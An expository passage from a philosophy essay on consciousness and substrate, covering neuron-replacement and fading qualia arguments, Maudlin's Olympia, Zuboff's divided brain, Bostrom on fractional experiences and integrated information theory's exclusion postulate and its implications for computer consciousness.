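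Chalmers could look for isomorphs that run more slowly, since his definition of functional organisation doesn't include how long each step takes. A vast computer that took a year to simulate one second of a brain's chemistry might then count as having the same organisation as the brain. But surgeons couldn't connect part of that computer to a living brain, because it would need almost nine hours to simulate one millisecond of the brain's activity. So no series of small replacements would lead from a person to the computer.

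### Two ways biology could matter

People who say that biology matters to consciousness may mean one of two things. They may mean that biological details matter because they affect how the brain functions, so a system without them would work differently. Or they may mean that these details matter even when the functioning is exactly the same, and only this second claim contradicts organisational invariance.

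The difference is easy to miss because the same writers often discuss both. In an exchange that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Ned Block first makes a claim about function, that chips might be unable to imitate the slow spread of chemicals between cells or the direct connections through which molecules flow from one neuron to another. He then assumes that the chips work perfectly and still denies that experience must stay the same. He thinks anyone who insists that it must is begging the question.

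Block has suggested that consciousness might depend on nervous systems' constant switching between electrical and chemical signals. If this switching matters for its own sake, an all-electrical functional duplicate of a brain might have no experience. But Godfrey-Smith suggests that the switching may be close to inevitable in any complex nervous system. Chemicals broadcast through a brain are too slow for some purposes, and purely electrical connections are fast but might be hard to rewire through learning. The chemistry would then matter because of what it allows the brain to do.

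Godfrey-Smith's own theory is mainly about how brains work, and he thinks experience depends on large-scale electrical rhythms as well as on the connections between cells. Part of his evidence comes from an experiment by Grabowska and colleagues, in which flies saw a large object and a small one flickering at different rates. A fly normally attends to the larger object, and its brain activity follows that object's flicker. When the experimenters activated a reward circuit to make the small object more attractive, the flies attended to it more often, and a faster rhythm in their brains synchronized with the small object's flicker.

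This connects the rhythm with attention, but it doesn't show that a fly without the rhythm would feel nothing. Godfrey-Smith allows that an artificial system might be conscious without being alive or made of the same materials as a nervous system, provided its hardware was much more like a nervous system than present computers are. Someone who holds this view can accept organisational invariance and still deny that present computers are conscious. So can a supporter of integrated information theory who objects to the way computers are wired.

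Schwitzgebel's blog post *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) divides biological views differently. On one kind, computers can't match even the broad abilities of a conscious animal, such as learning flexibly or picking out objects by sight. On the other, a computer might match all of these and still feel nothing, because consciousness needs some low-level process that the computer lacks. The second kind needn't conflict with organisational invariance. A robot frog could behave just like a real one but have completely different inner workings, in which case the two frogs wouldn't be isomorphs.

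Schwitzgebel thinks defenders of both kinds of view have a lot to prove. Those who hold the first must identify an ability that consciousness requires and show that computers can't have it, while those who hold the second must explain why consciousness makes so little difference to what a creature can do.

### Conscious without neurons

In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel concludes that the replacement argument fails. His first reason, which he has given before, is that nobody should trust what a half-replaced person says about their experience. His second, which comes from Cao, is that a device that reproduced everything a neuron does would probably have to be another neuron.

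He doesn't conclude that consciousness needs neurons. He and Jeremy Pober defend the opposite view in a draft from May 2026, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*. A substrate is the material in which something is realised, and they call consciousness substrate flexible if it can occur in substantially different materials. They agree that human-like experience may need something very like a human brain, but deny that all experience does. Their argument develops the thought about alien species with which Schwitzgebel defended a similar conclusion earlier:

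1. The universe contains, at some time in its history, at least a thousand species that pursue goals, communicate and cooperate in ways about as complex as ours.
2. These species are made of substantially different materials.
3. Some of the species made of different materials are conscious.
4. So consciousness can occur in substantially different materials.

A thousand species is a cautious estimate. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, so the first premise requires only one such species per billion galaxies. Pober and Schwitzgebel cite a survey of scientific estimates in which the median was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy.

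They support the second premise with chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a set of twenty amino acids, but there are about 10<sup>54</sup> possible sets made from the same elements. Other environments might also favour other elements. In clouds of sulphuric acid like those of Venus, silicon forms a much wider range of stable compounds than in water, so living things there might use it in their molecules. They would probably still need carbon for the backbone, because long chains of silicon seem to require conditions that rule out the rest of the chemistry.

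The third premise depends on what Pober and Schwitzgebel call the Copernican Principle of Consciousness. According to this principle, we should assume, without evidence to the contrary, that we aren't specially privileged among species that behave in equally sophisticated ways. If only 2 percent of those species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them. Pober and Schwitzgebel suppose that at least 20 percent are conscious, which would be two hundred species, and they think it unlikely that all of them share our chemistry.

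This is the weakest step, because conscious beings would find themselves conscious however rare consciousness was, so it isn't clear how much luck there is to explain. Even so, somebody who thinks that only Earth's chemistry can support experience should be able to say what is special about it. A list of things that neurons do shows that an alien cell would probably work differently from a neuron, but it gives no reason to think the alien feels nothing.

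The alien argument also avoids the problem of trusting Joe, because it doesn't involve anyone with a partly replaced brain. For the same reason, it can't show what would happen to such a person. Even if aliens with silicon in their cells have rich experiences, a human might still lose hers as surgeons gradually replaced her neurons with alien cells.

The argument also doesn't settle whether computer chips can support experience, and Pober and Schwitzgebel, who make it, disagree about this. Pober thinks we should assume that a material can't support consciousness until we have reason to think it can, and he finds no such reason for current chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that some unfamiliar materials can support consciousness, it is arbitrary to exclude another that can support equally sophisticated behaviour. But in his book he allows more suspicion of machines than of aliens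 when people have designed or selected the machines to imitate conscious beings. He also says that consciousness may turn out to need biological processes that no AI system will have in the next five to thirty years.

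## Does experience depend on connections that are never used?

Chalmers's definition of functional organisation specifies how each part of a system would respond to every possible combination of inputs and earlier states. To preserve that organisation, a chip that replaces a neuron must be able to respond as the neuron would, even to signals that may never arrive. Suppose surgeons left every event in a brain unchanged and altered only what would have happened if some signal had been different. Anyone who ties experience to functional organisation has to say whether this could change what the person feels.

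### A brain in pieces

Zuboff, in *The Story of a Brain*, a philosophical story from 1981, imagines a rich young man whose body is rotting away, except for his nervous system. His scientist friends keep his brain in a bath of nutrients and stimulate it with electrodes, so that it goes through the patterns of firing that pleasant situations would have caused. They all believe that what a person experiences depends on the pattern of activity in the nervous system. One night a drunken watchman stumbles into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The scientists try to carry on as before:

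1. They plan to run a wire from each severed neuron to its old partner in the other hemisphere. But impulses would take slightly longer to travel along the wires, which would garble the overall pattern.
2. Someone suggests radio, which has the same problem.
3. They settle on "impulse cartridges", which feed each hemisphere, on a schedule, exactly the impulses it would have received from the other. Nothing passes between the hemispheres any more, so they can be in laboratories on opposite sides of town.
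4. They stop worrying about whether the hemispheres run at the same time, or even on the same day.
5. Ten centuries later, so many people have joined the project that every neuron has its own bath, cartridge and attendant. The attendants have gone back to firing the neurons in the right order, without thinking about why it should matter.

A scientist called Cassander worries about each change. He suggests that the hemispheres may have to be close together, or that one may have to affect the other. His colleagues always reply that each neuron receives the same impulses it would have received anyway, so nothing in the brain could register the difference, and the young man would still say he was enjoying himself if somebody attached a mouth to the brain.

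The project ends when an attendant called Spoilar works out what this answer implies. If distance, order and causal connection don't matter, one neuron of each type firing once would be enough for every possible experience, and such neurons are already firing in everybody's head. People would then have every experience whatever the world was like, so they couldn't trust the experiences from which they learned about neurons. Spoilar concludes that the theory undermines itself unless Cassander was at least partly right.

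Wires and radio are the least troubling proposals, because they preserve each hemisphere's dependence on the other. The delay is a problem only because the rest of the brain runs at its normal speed, and slowing everything down in proportion would solve it. The cartridges, however, remove the dependence. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, points out that in an ordinary brain it may be true that if neuron A had not fired, neuron B would not have fired either. Once a cartridge drives B, B fires whatever A does. For a functionalist, then, the cartridges end the organisation of the brain as a whole, even though every neuron fires as before.

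### Olympia

Maudlin doesn't think this is enough to save computational theories of consciousness. He asks how little a machine could do and still be conscious according to such a theory. His example is a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and changes symbols on a tape. A table specifies what the machine does next for each combination of its internal state and the symbol it is reading.

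He argues that three claims can't all be true:

1. Any machine that runs a certain program on a certain tape has a certain experience, such as a toothache.
2. Only a machine that is performing a nontrivial computation can have that experience.
3. What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period, so adding an inert object that never interacts with the system makes no difference.

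Maudlin starts with Klara, a clockwork machine that runs the toothache program. Its tape is a row of water troughs, and each trough stores one symbol by being full or empty. He rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them during the toothache. If Klara returns to a trough, he puts a second one further along and joins the two with a pipe. A mechanical arm can then make the same changes Klara would have made by moving from left to right, filling some troughs and emptying others. But the arm would do this whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't computing anything of interest.

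Olympia consists of the arm and many copies of Klara, one for each step of the program and one to take over at the end. A wooden block jams the gears of each copy, holding it in the state Klara would have reached at that step. A chain connects the block to a float in the corresponding trough. If the trough held the wrong amount of water, the float would move and pull out the block, and that copy of Klara would take over from the arm. Olympia therefore responds correctly to any tape, as running the program requires. But when the tape is the expected one, no float moves, and only the arm does anything.

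According to the first two claims, Olympia has a toothache and the arm on its own doesn't. But the same things happen in both cases, so the third claim implies they have the same experience. Maudlin adds to the problem by imagining a strip of metal hung between the gears of each copy of Klara. The strip touches nothing, but it would jam the gears if the block ever came out. Olympia is then no longer running the program, so the toothache should be gone. He also imagines the chains slowly rusting until they would snap if a float pulled on them. The toothache would then end on some particular run, even though nothing moved differently.

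Maudlin uses a pinball table to answer the objection that unused machinery changes what kind of physical activity is going on. If somebody removes a few pins that the ball never comes near, a ball launched the same way will take the same path for the same reasons. Removing the pins changes only the paths the ball would have taken after a different launch.

Maudlin also applies the argument to brains. Suppose researchers record every neuron in a person's brain during two periods and find exactly the same pattern of firing, but between the periods somebody cuts a synapse that played no part in either. Maudlin says a computationalist would have to allow that the person may have been conscious the first time and not the second. This overstates the importance of one synapse, because organisational invariance allows some differences in organisation to make no difference to experience. But if somebody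 kept cutting unused connections, the brain would eventually be as unresponsive as the arm. A computationalist who thinks the arm feels nothing must say that experience changes at some point during the cutting, although no neuron ever fires differently.

In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle replies that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness is still viable. The distinction is useful, but if only the actual computation matters, a computationalist needs to explain, without relying on how the arm would respond to a different tape, why the arm isn't performing that computation.

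### A backup that never acts

Maudlin does not rule out conscious brains made of silicon, or even of water pipes. He prefers a version of functionalism based on which events actually cause which. On that view, Zuboff's cartridges matter to experience because they replace the causal links between neurons, while Olympia's idle machinery doesn't matter because it causes nothing.

An event can have a cause that it does not depend on. Suppose neuron A regularly makes neuron B fire, and somebody installs a cartridge that would fire B at the same moment if A ever stayed silent. A never stays silent, so the cartridge never acts. A still causes B to fire, but B would now fire even without A.

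Now suppose every neuron has such a backup. If only actual causes matter, the person feels the same as before. If experience requires each firing to depend on earlier ones, the person may have no more experience than a brain scattered across the galaxy. In that case, attaching devices that did nothing would have ended the person's experience without changing anything that happened in the brain.

A functionalist can avoid this by asking what the neurons would do without anything attached to them. That seems reasonable for the cartridges, but it is harder to apply to Olympia. The wooden blocks and the metal strips both hold gears still, yet the machine runs the program only because the blocks are there. The functionalist would need a principled reason to count the blocks as part of the machine and the strips as attachments.

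### Deleting what the robot never does

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, uses the reasoning of Chalmers's fading qualia argument against him. He begins with a machine described by Alan Turing, a wheel with three positions that clicks to the next position once a second unless somebody applies a brake. If we know the brake will stay off, the wheel goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A mileage counter goes through a matching sequence if we call its first and fourth readings "1", its second and fifth "2", and its third and sixth "3".

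The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued along these lines in 1988 that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, realises every simple automaton without inputs. Chalmers replied that such automata are too simple to matter for a theory of mind. An automaton with inputs has a branching structure, which the counter doesn't reproduce because it has nothing corresponding to what the wheel would do if somebody applied the brake. Maudlin's argument doesn't need Putnam's claim. As *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"* (2018) points out, he assumes that suitable requirements about what a system would do are enough to rule out rocks.

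Bishop tries to show that these requirements can't matter to experience. He imagines a robot that looks at a red square and repeatedly reports its colour, using a program that copies the fine-grained organisation of a conscious being. An engineer deletes, one by one, the program branches that the robot isn't going to take, until it can only follow a single fixed sequence. If the original robot has a vivid experience of red and the final one has none, the experience must fade or disappear somewhere in between. But each deletion removes only something the robot was never going to do, so Bishop thinks both robots must have the same experience. Since he also thinks any physical object can match a fixed sequence, he concludes that if a program is enough for experience, then experience is everywhere, which he takes as a reason to reject functionalism.

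Mallah quotes a reply from Chalmers's website in *The partial brain thought experiment*. Chalmers thinks the deletions, which turn the robot into a "wind-up" system, would plausibly destroy its beliefs little by little. The fading qualia argument is about someone whose beliefs stay the same while his experience fades, so it doesn't apply to the robot. Chalmers admits it may be hard to see how sensitivity to things that never happen could affect something intrinsic like consciousness, but he says it is hard to see how any physical property could.

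His point about belief is plausible, because something that would answer "red" whatever it was looking at isn't really judging the colour. Bishop replies with a case in which the link between the robot's camera and its image memory breaks, leaving the image of a red square in the memory. The robot will report a red square whatever is in front of it, but its program receives the same numbers as before. Bishop concludes that its experience also stays the same, much like a person's hallucination of red.

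But the broken camera only cuts the program off from the world. If somebody changed the numbers in the image memory, the program would still give a different report. The deletions also remove this sensitivity to the memory, so Bishop hasn't shown that they are harmless.

Mallah has two better objections to Chalmers's reply. The first is that people who think silicon can't support experience can say the same thing, that replacing neurons with chips gradually destroys a person's beliefs and leaves only the behaviour. They would have to explain why belief depends on neurons, whereas it is fairly natural to think that it depends on how someone would respond to different evidence. But Chalmers's reply doesn't rule their view out. The second is that an engineer could delete branches only in the robot's visual system and leave intact the part that forms beliefs about its experience. The robot would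 then presumably still believe that it saw red. If its experience of red had gone, it would be making the kind of mistake that Chalmers finds unbelievable in Joe.

### A brain that gets smaller

Mallah thinks such mistakes are possible and suggests a simpler way to produce them. Surgeons remove parts of a brain without replacing them. They supply exactly the signals the missing parts would have sent at the edges of the gap, so every remaining neuron fires as it would have in the whole brain. The surgeons continue until almost nothing is left.

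The person's experience can't stay the same throughout, since in the end there is no brain to have it. Mallah also finds it implausible that the experience would vanish all at once, so he concludes that it becomes more and more partial. For example, someone with a whole brain adds 23 and 45, gets 68, and notes that there was no need to carry a one. After the operation, the remaining part of the brain might work out only that twenty-something plus forty-something is sixty-something, with nothing to carry. It knows nothing about 3 plus 5 making 8, and it can't tell that anything is missing, because the signals it receives indicate that the rest of the sum went as usual.

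If the surgeons remove the visual system and leave the regions that form beliefs about experience, the remaining brain will believe that it sees. Mallah takes this to undermine the fading qualia argument. Chalmers could answer that this brain isn't working properly. That defence is stronger here than in Joe's case, because everyone can agree that a brain without a visual system has lost some of its functional organisation. But the remaining regions still handle the signals they receive as they always did, so the mistake doesn't come from bad reasoning. Schwitzgebel explained Joe's mistake in the same way.

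Mallah answers Bishop with the shrinking brain. For a computationalist, a part that can only run through a fixed sequence contributes no more than a missing part whose signals come from a recording. Deleting the robot's unused branches is therefore like removing pieces of its brain, and makes its experience partial in the same way.

The same idea suggests that each hemisphere of Zuboff's young man might support a smaller experience of its own once the cartridges take over, because each is then a partial brain with recorded inputs. Further divisions would produce more and smaller experiences, until the pieces were too small to have any. Mogensen supposes that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole, and anyone who agrees will doubt that a hemisphere in this position would feel anything.

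### One and a half experiences

Mallah's shrinking brain loses some of the content of its experience. The number of experiences might also change while their content stays the same. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states have one experience between them or two. The physical facts don't settle this, but Bostrom argues that there are two. The answer matters morally, because if there were only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and there would seem to be no moral objection to doing it.

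He then considers computers with unreliable components or with varying degrees of parallelism, and argues that some of them would have a fractional number of identical experiences. Imagine, for example, a conscious computer with 1,000 parts, each twice as thick as it needs to be. An engineer slides a sheet of insulation down the middle of one part after another. At the start there is one computer with one experience. By the end there are two thinner computers side by side, running the same program in step, and if Bostrom is right about duplicates, there are two experiences. If every part counts equally, then after the engineer has divided *k* parts the number of experiences is

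1 + *k*/1,000,

so when half of the parts are divided there are one and a half experiences. Other ways of weighting the parts would give different numbers in between.

All of the experience in the example has the same quality, so the extra half is neither faint nor incomplete. The two sides of each part carry the same signal at the same moment, so nothing needs to pass between them for the insulation to block. The insulation matters only because it would keep a fault on one side from affecting the other. Even if no fault ever occurs, the number of experiences depends on what would have happened if one had.

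Unreliable components raise the same issue. Suppose a component responds correctly to its input nine times out of ten and otherwise produces a random output. By luck, it might work perfectly throughout a toothache, so that every event was the same as in a reliable machine. A component that ignored its input could also produce the right outputs by luck, though it would be no better connected to the rest of the machine than a neuron on one of Zuboff's cartridges. If a reliable machine has one toothache and a machine made of random components has none, machines with partly reliable components might have some fraction of a toothache.

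Bostrom thinks these cases affect what we should conclude from neural replacement. They suggest, for instance, that the quantity of experience could fall to zero without its quality fading. Joe might experience a bright red and describe it correctly, although there was only 0.4 of that experience. The usual objection, that Joe would be mistaken about his own experience, wouldn't apply.

But 0.4 of an experience is hard to understand if it feels exactly like a whole one. Someone who accepts borderline cases could instead say that while the engineer inserts the insulation, it is indefinite whether there is one experience or two. The exact fraction would be useful only if we could learn something more from it, such as how much a pain matters.

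### Active parts and idle parts

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to keep what is right in Chalmers's view and Maudlin's. They argue that if consciousness depends on computation, the computation must belong to the system's own causal workings and not to an observer's description of them. This rules out rocks and recordings, which don't respond in the right way to interference. They agree with Chalmers that what a system would do matters, but they count only what the parts active in the actual run would do, and exclude machinery that merely stands by.

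They illustrate this with a variant of the two-part system that lights a lamp every four ticks. In this version, the right part reverses what the left part was doing if an input is on, and copies it otherwise. Both parts contribute at every tick, and changing either by hand would alter everything that followed. A device that only played back a recording of the system's output would have no such parts.

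Kanai and Ma describe Olympia's arm as the idle component, but in Maudlin's version the arm moves and the copies of Klara stand still. If their rule is applied to the components that are actually idle, it excludes the copies. The remaining arm isn't sensitive to the tape, so Olympia has no toothache and the metal strips make no difference. This avoids Maudlin's contradiction by accepting his conclusion that running the right program isn't enough for experience.

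Their rule may not eliminate unused connections. Suppose the right-hand part contains one mechanism for copying and another for reversing. While the input stays on, only the reversing mechanism runs, and an engineer could jam the copying mechanism without affecting anything that is running. If we treat the right-hand part as a single component, it is active, and jamming the copying mechanism changes what it would do. If we treat the two mechanisms as separate components, the jammed one was idle and doesn't count. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that they haven't settled which level of detail matters to consciousness. Until they do, it is unclear what their view implies about Bishop's robot, because his deletions can alter active parts in this way.

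### What each view has to accept

If unused connections matter, as Chalmers thinks, then rust on a chain that nobody pulls can determine whether the machine feels pain. This is less strange than losing consciousness because of something far away, since a rusty chain is physically different from a sound one, just as a fragile glass differs from a tough one even if nobody drops either. A perfect duplicate of Olympia would have the same rust, so experience could still be intrinsic to the machine as a whole. But Maudlin argues that a pain, unlike intelligence, is an event that is complete while it is happening. It is natural to think that intelligence depends partly on how someone would deal with other problems, but much less natural to think that a toothache depends on what would have happened with a different tape.

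If only actual causes matter, the chain is irrelevant, but Bishop's clockwork robot may be conscious, because each of its states still causes the next and the deletions removed nothing that was active. One could accept this without agreeing that rocks are conscious, since relabelling a rock's states doesn't give it the robot's causal structure. But one would also have to accept that something could have a vivid experience of red while being unable to respond to anything else. That seems easier to accept than a toothache that depends on an unused chain, though this view can't reduce causation to what would have happened otherwise.

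Anyone who says that the firings alone are enough for experience, and that even their actual causes don't matter, has to accept Spoilar's conclusion that every experience is already occurring in everyone's head.

Organisational invariance can be true whether or not unused connections matter, because functional isomorphs match in their unused connections as well as in the ones they use. These views disagree only about systems that go through the same states as a conscious brain but would respond differently if something changed.

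## How does integrated information theory decide which system is conscious?

According to both integrated information theory (IIT) and Chalmers's view, unused connections matter to experience. But Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who first proposed IIT, denies that a computer could have a brain's experiences by simulating the brain. He also thinks that when several overlapping systems might be conscious, only one of them is. If he is right, changing a brain's connections can change how many experiences there are as well as what they are like.

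The review *Integrated information theory* (2026) traces the theory to the hypothesis that every experience is both integrated, meaning that a person has it as a whole, and differentiated, meaning that it is one of a vast number they might have had. Tononi and his colleagues have revised the mathematics several times. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*.

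### From experience to physical systems

IIT's supporters start from the fact that experience exists. They then list five further properties that they think every conceivable experience has, and call these axioms. For each axiom they propose a postulate, a condition that a physical system has to meet to be conscious.

| Axiom | What every experience is like | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
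| Intrinsicality | It exists for whoever has it | Its units must affect one another |
| Information | It is this specific experience | Its current state must select one past state and one future state |
| Integration | It is a whole | It must do this as a whole, not as separate parts |
| Exclusion | It contains what it contains, no less and no more | It must do this as one definite set of units |
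| Composition | It has a structure | Its subsets must select states of other subsets, in ways that overlap |

Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from axioms to postulates as an "inference to a good explanation". Because it isn't a deduction, someone could accept all five axioms and still reject a postulate. Four of the five postulates determine which systems are conscious, and the remaining one, composition, concerns what an experience is like.

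### Cutting a system at its weakest point

A system's φs, or "small phi", measures how much of its influence over itself it would lose if somebody cut it apart at its weakest point. To find it:

1. Choose a set of units, and hold everything outside the set fixed in its current state.
2. Work out how probable the set's current state makes each possible next state and each possible previous state.
3. Select the next state with the most "intrinsic information". This is *p* × log<sub>2</sub>(*p*/*r*), where *p* is the state's probability given the current state, and *r* is its average probability over all the states the set could be in now. Select a previous state in a similar way.
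4. Divide the set into parts and replace the signals between them with random noise, in one direction or both. If the selected next state now has probability *q*, the loss on the future side is *p* × log<sub>2</sub>(*p*/*q*). A similar formula gives the loss on the past side. Keep the smaller of the two.
5. Do this for every possible division. The weakest is the one with the smallest loss relative to the number of possible connections it cuts. The actual loss at that division is φs.

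Without the adjustment in the last step, separating a single unit would often look like the weakest division just because it cuts few connections.

The two-part system that lights a lamp every four ticks, where the left part copies the right and the right part reverses the left, is simple enough to calculate by hand. The current state leads to one next state with certainty, so *p* is 1. If noise replaces the signals in both directions, each part has an even chance of doing what it would have done, so *q* is 1/4 and the loss is

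1 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2.

The loss on the past side is also 2, because each state has only one possible predecessor. Noise in one direction causes a loss of only 1, but it cuts half as many connections, so the relative loss is the same. When divisions tie like this, IIT 4.0 uses the one with the larger actual loss, so the pair's φs is 2. If each part followed its rule only 90 percent of the time, φs would fall to about 1.4.

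Each part alone has a φs of zero, because what it does next doesn't depend on what it is doing now. The pair plus the lamp also has a φs of zero, because the lamp doesn't affect the other two parts and cutting its outputs makes no difference. This is why the divisions have to be directional. According to IIT, something that only receives signals from a conscious system isn't part of it.

### Searching for complexes

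Many overlapping sets of units in the same network can have a φs above zero, and the exclusion postulate selects among them. The set with the highest φs in the whole network is a complex, which excludes every other set that shares a unit with it. The search then repeats among the remaining units until none are left.

Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three units. Two of the units together have a φs of 0.17, all three have 0.13, and one unit alone has 0.06. The pair is therefore a complex, and the whole network isn't conscious, although its φs is above zero.

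*System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) reports a search on eight noisy units. It found three complexes: a single unit with a strong connection to itself (φs = 0.49), a cluster of five units (0.12) and a pair (0.06). The cluster counts as conscious even though its φs is lower than the single unit's, because it shares no units with the other complexes. Its subsets have low φs because each has a weak point where a cut breaks no strong connection. The weak point disappears and φs rises substantially only when the fifth unit closes the loop.

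The number of candidate sets doubles with each added unit. A network of 300 units has more candidate sets than the observable universe has atoms, so nobody can run this search on a brain. IIT's supporters extrapolate their claims about brains and computers from tiny simulated networks and from anatomy.

### Two modules and a cable

An invented example shows what exclusion implies about changing connections. Two modules, A and B, each have a φs of 10, and a cable joins them. The joined system has a φs of 20*c*, where *c* is the coupling strength, and every other overlapping set has a φs well below the highest of these three.

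| Coupling *c* | φs of A | φs of B | φs of A and B joined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 10 | 10 | 9.8 | Two experiences |
| 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | A tie |
| 0.51 | 10 | 10 | 10.2 | One experience |

The φs of the joined system rises smoothly from 9.8 to 10.2, but the number of experiences drops from two to one. Chalmers was right that continuous dependencies can't add up to a discontinuous one, but finding the set with the highest φs isn't a continuous operation, because a tiny increase in one set's φs can change which set is highest. IIT's supporters can therefore explain how a smooth physical change could have a sudden effect on experience, and why the effect would occur at one point rather than another. Chalmers could still object to the rule that only the highest value counts, since that rule creates the discontinuity.

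The rule compares the φs values of different sets but never adds them. At a coupling of 0.51, one system with a φs of 10.2 replaces two whose values total 20. The order of the search matters too. Suppose that B's φs were 6 and the joined system's were 8. The joined system would have a higher φs than B but a lower one than A, so A would be the first complex. The joined system would then be excluded because it contains A, and B would still be conscious.

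If overlapping sets tie for the highest φs, Albantakis and colleagues move on to the next best set that isn't tied. Marshall and colleagues explain that neither of the tied sets is definite, so they exclude each other. At a coupling of exactly 0.5, A and B each tie with the joined system that contains them, so all three are excluded. At that moment there would be neither one large experience nor the two original ones, and only other sets, such as smaller ones inside A and B, could be conscious.

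An exact tie between unrelated numbers is very unlikely, but symmetry can produce one. If three identical modules are in a row, the left-hand pair and the right-hand pair have the same φs and share the middle module.

If the coupling swings back and forth across 0.5, the boundary flickers, so there are two experiences, then one, then two again. This could happen in a brain without anyone cutting or adding connections. According to the published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the dense connections between groups of cortical neurons may become ineffective in early slow-wave sleep, even though the fibres are still there.

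In a real network, φs wouldn't rise in proportion to the coupling, and changing the connections between two modules might also change the φs of each. But calculations show the same general pattern. Marshall and colleagues compared two networks of four units. φs was 0.34 in the network whose connections had no weak point, and 0.15 in the one made of two tightly linked pairs with weak links between them. In the published version of IIT 4.0, a network of three weakly connected pairs is three separate complexes. A network of six units with a φs of 0.15 isn't conscious as a whole, because four of its units together have a φs of 0.27, even though an outside observer would see all six acting together as a highly integrated system.

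### How much experience a complex has

In IIT, a system with a high φs is conscious if no overlapping set has a higher one, but how much experience it has is measured by a different quantity, Φ or "big phi". Within a complex, some subsets of units specify a particular cause and effect among the complex's own units. Albantakis and colleagues call these causal distinctions, and they call the overlaps between them relations. Each distinction and relation has its own value of integrated information, and Φ is the sum of these values. IIT's supporters identify the experience itself with the structure that the distinctions and relations form.

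A system's φs and Φ can be very different. In a ring of six units, each of which copies the one before it, φs is 1.74 and Φ is 7.65. Adding units to the ring wouldn't raise its φs. Another network of six units, each with its own pattern of connections, has more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452.

Exclusion depends only on φs, so a set with a slightly higher φs could apparently displace an overlapping set with a far higher Φ. A small change in connections could then replace a rich experience with a poor one, without consciousness fading gradually or disappearing completely.

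Both quantities also depend on the current state of the units. In one published example, a network of five units has a φs of 1.1 and a Φ of 22.26. If one active unit switches off, φs changes slightly and Φ falls. If two overlapping sets of units have almost the same φs, a slight change like this could change which one is conscious. The boundary could then flicker during ordinary activity, even if the connections stay the same.

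Disabling the unit has a much larger effect than switching it off. A unit that is off could have been on, and this possibility is part of what the network can do to itself. Fixing the unit in the off position shrinks the complex to the other four units and lowers Φ to 3.35. The unit is off in both cases, so the difference in experience comes entirely from what it could have done. Maudlin found it hard to believe that damage to a part that was doing nothing could change what someone feels, but IIT's supporters accept this. They also think that a working brain whose neurons were all silent could have an experience, perhaps one of empty space or "pure presence".

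### Why only one system is conscious

Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, defend exclusion with the example of a person looking at a bedroom. The person sees the whole visual field, rather than only its left half, and sees nothing behind their head. The experience has a definite border, so Tononi and Boly conclude that the set of units responsible for it must have one too.

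To determine which set is conscious, integrated information theory relies on the principle of maximal existence, that "what exists is what exists the most". Albantakis and colleagues argue that if having the highest φs is the reason for counting a set as a single conscious entity, it is also a reason for not counting the sets that overlap with it. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch also appeal to parsimony, since it is simpler to suppose that a brain has one experience than many overlapping ones.

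Parsimony is a weak reason for exclusion. Exclusion reduces the number of experiences but not the number of sets with a high φs, and it adds a law to the theory. The argument for exclusion relies mostly on the principle of maximal existence, and critics doubt that the definiteness of experience supports that principle. Mørch also thinks that exclusion makes consciousness depend on a system's surroundings.

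Tononi and Boly accept that the whole brain, the heart and the body are probably highly integrated, but they say that these exist only for an observer, not for themselves. The conscious part of the brain is probably a large region towards the back of the cortex, where specialised neurons have dense, overlapping connections. The rest of the brain would form many tiny complexes, which they call "ontological dust" and don't regard as conscious in any meaningful way. So when a large complex breaks up, IIT allows that some experience remains in its place, but implies that it is too slight to matter.

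### Chips, people and computers

In IIT, the chemistry of neurons has no special role. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as a person if its causal structure were very similar to a human brain's. Chalmers's surgeons might therefore be able to replace every neuron without affecting experience.

But in IIT 4.0, a chip has to do more than send the right signals. Each unit of a complex must itself be integrated, with a higher φs than any system made from its parts. A neuron might meet this condition while a chip full of ordinary digital circuits failed it. The chip would then drop out of the complex, much as the disabled unit did in the network of five. If this happened with each replacement, the patient's experience would shrink while he went on describing it as before. So under IIT, the effect of neuron replacement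 on experience depends on the chips' internal structure, which Chalmers's argument treats as irrelevant.

People would be worse replacements for a system's parts than chips. Two relays could form the two-part system that lights the lamp, and if nothing inside them had a higher φs, the pair would have a minimal experience of its own. Two people pressing buttons could follow the same rules, but their brains presumably have a much higher φs, and each brain overlaps with the pair. So the two people would not be conscious as a pair, despite having the same functional organisation as the relays. This directly contradicts organisational invariance. It also blocks Chalmers's extension of his argument from chips to homunculi, at least if the homunculi are conscious and have a higher φs than the brain they are running.

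Tononi and Koch consider a computer that simulates a human brain down to its individual synapses. They suspect that the computer would have almost no experience, because each element of a digital circuit receives signals from and sends signals to only a few others. The computer would divide into many tiny complexes, each lasting about as long as a tick of its clock. *What we are is more than what we do* adds that this would be true whatever software was running. The simulated neurons may be densely connected, but those connections are part of the program, and φs depends on the physical circuits.

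By 2025, Tononi and Boly were going beyond this suspicion and claiming that IIT's postulates can already be used to prove that present-day computers would not share our experience, even if they were functionally equivalent to us. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay and colleagues (2024) argue for this by analysing small networks alongside a basic stored-program computer that simulates them. They conclude that the computer can reproduce what a network does without reproducing its experience. This result assumes IIT, and extending it from a model computer to a real one simulating a whole brain is again an extrapolation.

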